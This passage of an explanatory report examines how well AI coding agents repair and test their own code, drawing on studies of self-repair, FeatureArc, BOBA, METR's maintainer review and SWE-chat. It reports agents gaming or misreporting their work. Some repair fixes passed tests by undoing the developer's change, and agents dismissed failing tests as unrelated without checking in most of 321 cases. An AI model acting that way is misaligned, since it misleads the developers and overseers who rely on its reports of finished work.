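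Self-repair brought modest gains on APPS, where GPT-4 improved by up to 8% and GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing. The balance between new programs and repairs also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote 2 programs and made 10 repairs to each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the number of starting programs, since having more of them makes it more likely that one is nearly correct and therefore easier to repair.

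The models' main weakness was explaining what had gone wrong. Sixteen programmers wrote two explanations for each of 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time when it used the programmers' explanations and 33.3% when it used its own. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were obviously inaccurate.

Newer models do better at self-repair if they are large enough. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared self-repair with fresh attempts on HumanEval, using four models from 2024 and 2025. Self-repair matched or beat fresh attempts for all but the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The repairs ran at a temperature of 0 and the fresh attempts at 0.8, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

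*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separated these effects in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Real error messages helped no more than uninformative ones. Seeing their own failed program lowered the pass rate of the two smallest models by 6 to 7 percentage points, probably because they copied their mistakes. A completion tool that uses a small model for speed should therefore generate a new suggestion instead of repairing the failed one. The much larger 2026 models in Farrag's review experiment, by contrast, could usually repair the short buggy programs they rejected.

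Near miss A is easy to repair if the test captures printed output, since the error message shows that the test expected 6 and got nothing. If the test wrongly compares the returned value, A passes and the correct function fails, so self-repair would turn the correct function into A. Near miss B is just as easy to repair if a test includes a negative even number. Without such a test, there is no error message to start the repair.

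Google has tried repair on code that developers are still writing. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, which proposes fixes when a change makes tests fail. Developers applied 59.69% of the fixes they previewed in the editor and 37.84% of those they previewed in the code review tool. In interviews, some said they looked at a fix during review, then applied it in the editor so they could edit it further.

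Some of FlowAgent's fixes reversed the developer's change, which made the tests pass by removing the work in progress. In other cases the fix was correct but the developer typed it by hand instead of applying it, so the share of fixes applied understates the share that were correct.

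## Judging code from agents that run tests first

A coding agent repairs its own drafts much as FlowAgent repairs a developer's. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises. Once its checks pass, it reports that the work is finished. The programmer never sees the first draft and has to judge only the faults that testing missed.

### Near misses A and B in the loop

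Suppose an agent's first draft of `sum_even` is near miss A. The agent puts the line `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4])` in a script and runs it. The task asked for printed output, but nothing appears in the terminal, so the agent changes `return total` to `print(total)` and runs the script again. This time the script prints 6.

This works only if the agent checks what the function itself prints. If the script wraps the call in `print`, as in `print(sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]))`, near miss A displays 6 and looks finished.

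If the first draft is near miss B, the agent sees 6 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and 0 for `[7, 9]`, and stops. A list with a negative even number would expose the fault, unless the agent also overlooked the word "positive" when writing its tests.

In an invented example with 100 such tasks, the agent's tests expose 14 of the 15 drafts like A but only 5 of the 15 like B. The agent repairs every fault it finds.

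| | First drafts | Finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 89 |
| Like near miss A | 15 | 1 |
| Like near miss B | 15 | 10 |

The number of faulty functions falls from 30 to 11, but 10 of those 11 are now like B. With the earlier figures (a 40% chance of missing the fault in B and 30 minutes lost each time), the time lost later falls from 180 minutes to 120. But if programmers read tested code less carefully and their chance of missing the fault rises to 60%, they lose 180 minutes again.

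### What the agents' own tests miss

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' own tests agree with independent ones. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, had ten agents build 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages each. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a Tencent model. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

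The last test the agent ran had passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Testing may still have helped, because agents tend to stop when their tests pass, and by then they have fixed whatever those tests could find. A passing final test therefore gives little information about the faults that remain.

The cases most like near miss B are 239 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement, its tests had passed and the previous stage was sound, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 54.4% of them, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification. One of the researchers inspected 60 such stages and found that in 34, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation the code failed to meet, just as the request for `sum_even` includes the word "positive".

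Faults like A also got through. In 228 of the 1,304 failed stages, the agent's code didn't compile with the hidden tests, usually because of a missing name or a wrong parameter or return type. The agent's own tests presumably used its own names and types, so they could pass. Many of these faults may be quick to fix, but the study didn't measure repairs. The original developers changed 426 lines of source code in the median stage, so many of the other failures were probably too large to count as near misses.

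Agents also dismissed failures in their own tests. They ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of those they claimed that the failure was unrelated or already there. They had checked this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the starting code.

Agents can repair many of these faults once they know that something is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent models chains of 20 requests for changes to real Python projects. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code the agent had left behind. When tests failed after a request and nobody told the agent, it repaired 8% to 30% of the failures during the next request, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, with no other detail, the range was 28% to 60%.

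With only the bare message, agents had to search blindly for the fault, and the share of chains in which they broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. In a test with two of the models, telling agents once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Cuadron and Gupta, of Amazon, also tried other models as reviewers, but these judged only 53% of the implementations correctly, far worse than the models in Farrag's experiment with short programs.

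A person can catch what an agent's tests miss by using the program for real work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote their own versions of existing utilities without access to the originals. One large program passed all the tests the agents had written for it, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug.

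A reviewer can also run an agent's new tests on the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that the tests in most of agents' merged fixes for slow code also pass on the unfixed version. A speed fix normally leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary test can't show whether the code got faster. For near miss B, running the tests on the old code would show that a test with `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is useless, because it passes both before and after someone adds `n > 0`.

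Agents' tests may be no weaker than human ones. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares human and agent test suites across more than 200,000 files and finds a similar split between strong and weak assertions in both, although the agents' tests were more likely to give different results from one run to the next.

### What maintainers reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The benchmark's tests had passed for 265 of the patches.

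The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people. They approved 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

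The adjusted gap depends on a small sample of 47 patches, so the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation from METR's counts, the gap would be about 18 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, which is large in either case.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the issue or has bugs.
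- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Code rejected for either of the first two reasons behaves wrongly. If near miss B passed the tests, a maintainer would still reject it because its core functionality is wrong. Code with only a quality problem does what the user asked, so it isn't a near miss as defined here, though someone still has to revise it.

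The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found core faults in more of the patches that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

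METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, a form of partial credit. If a rating above 80% counts as a pass, the raw gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. Assuming that the maintainers rated every patch they approved above 80%, about a third of the patches that passed the tests but failed review were, in their judgement, nearly ready.

The newest model in these results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and the later models in the Tencent and Amazon studies may do better in review. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. METR says the gap makes the slowdown in its first productivity trial slightly less surprising.

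The benchmark's tests also reject some correct patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task where many correct patches fail because the tests import a function with a specific name that a valid solution doesn't need. Such rejections were probably rare in METR's sample, since a check of 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

### How much agent code people keep

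In ordinary use, people can ask an agent for changes before they commit anything. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work. Of the code that agents wrote in these sessions, 59.4% ended up in commits.

Other papers often give a lower figure. Liang and colleagues cite 44%, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) attributes that number to 6,000 sessions. The figure comes from the first release of the data in April 2026, when the share was 44.3%. The September release has more than three times as many repositories and a smaller share of sessions with Claude Code, so the 15-point rise in five months doesn't show that agents improved by that much.

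People rewrote less than 3% of the agents' code by hand. They deleted 29.8% of it, and the agents rewrote 8.1%, typically after the user objected. A user who notices near miss A in an agent's change will probably tell the agent to print the result rather than fix the code by hand.

How people divided the work varied widely:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| The person wrote all of it | 25.0% |
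| The person and the agent both contributed | 33.9% |
| The agent wrote at least 99% | 41.1% |

The last group grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Even so, users rarely accepted everything the agent did. In sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of all prompts.

People kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when both contributed, perhaps because they checked it less. Commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, according to an automatic scanner, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone.

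The 59.4% figure is probably too high for agent use in general. The data exclude sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent wrote. The sample also consists of early adopters, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

How long code survives after a merge is also hard to interpret. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 open-source repositories and compared agent and human code in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. People made most of the later changes to agent code in every version of the analysis.

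### More code to review

Agents increase the amount of code that someone has to check. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of agent activity, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub and found signs of an agent in 17.8% of them on December 1. The true share may be higher, because an agent's work doesn't always carry a visible label.

Pull requests are also getting larger. Cursor reports that the median among its users more than doubled in size between January 2026 and the latest update of its index. Cursor, which sells agents, presents this as evidence of higher output, but larger pull requests also give reviewers more to read. At the invented speed used earlier (15 seconds for the six lines of `sum_even`), a reviewer would need about 18 minutes to read a 426-line change, in which near miss B would be one short condition.

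Reviewers may not always spend that time. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that, in a set of 358 performance fixes from 2025, a third party reviewed or commented on 52% of the agents' fixes and 59% of the human ones.

Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 people in October 2025. Its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* concludes that faster code generation hasn't brought the large productivity gains many expected and that verification is now holding developers back. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it profits if readers believe this. The conclusion fits the evidence above but doesn't show how many hours developers spend on review.

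### Completion tools beside agents

Most professional developers now use agents, though surveys differ on how often. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts daily use in April at 37%, up from 14% in 2025. Its respondents included students and researchers, but even among developers the figure was 40%. JetBrains sells agents, and it recruits and weights its sample differently, so a few months of growth probably don't explain the whole gap.

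Neither survey result shows how many people still use inline completion. The best direct comparison comes from Cursor, which offers both agents and completion. According to daily.dev's *The third era of AI software development*, a summary of a February 2026 post by Cursor's chief executive, Cursor had twice as many agent users as completion users. Cursor has promoted agents heavily, so the ratio may be different in other editors. Completion is still a standard feature, and JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.2 Help* lists it as enabled by default.

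Findings about acceptance rates, delays of a fraction of a second and the habit of taking the top suggestion apply only to completion tools, which suggest short pieces of code while someone types. An agent's user makes far fewer decisions, each about far more code. The order of candidates also matters less to that user if the agent tests several and delivers only one.

Other findings still apply to agents. Nobody could use completion logs to tell correct code from a near miss that had gone unnoticed, and the same is true of commits and merges. The time calculation also applies, but reading takes longer and repairs take less time. Once the user has noticed a fault like A, the agent can fix it after a short message, but the user still has to notice a fault like B.

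An agent could help with that by asking the user to confirm a test before it writes the code, as TiCoder does. But in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.
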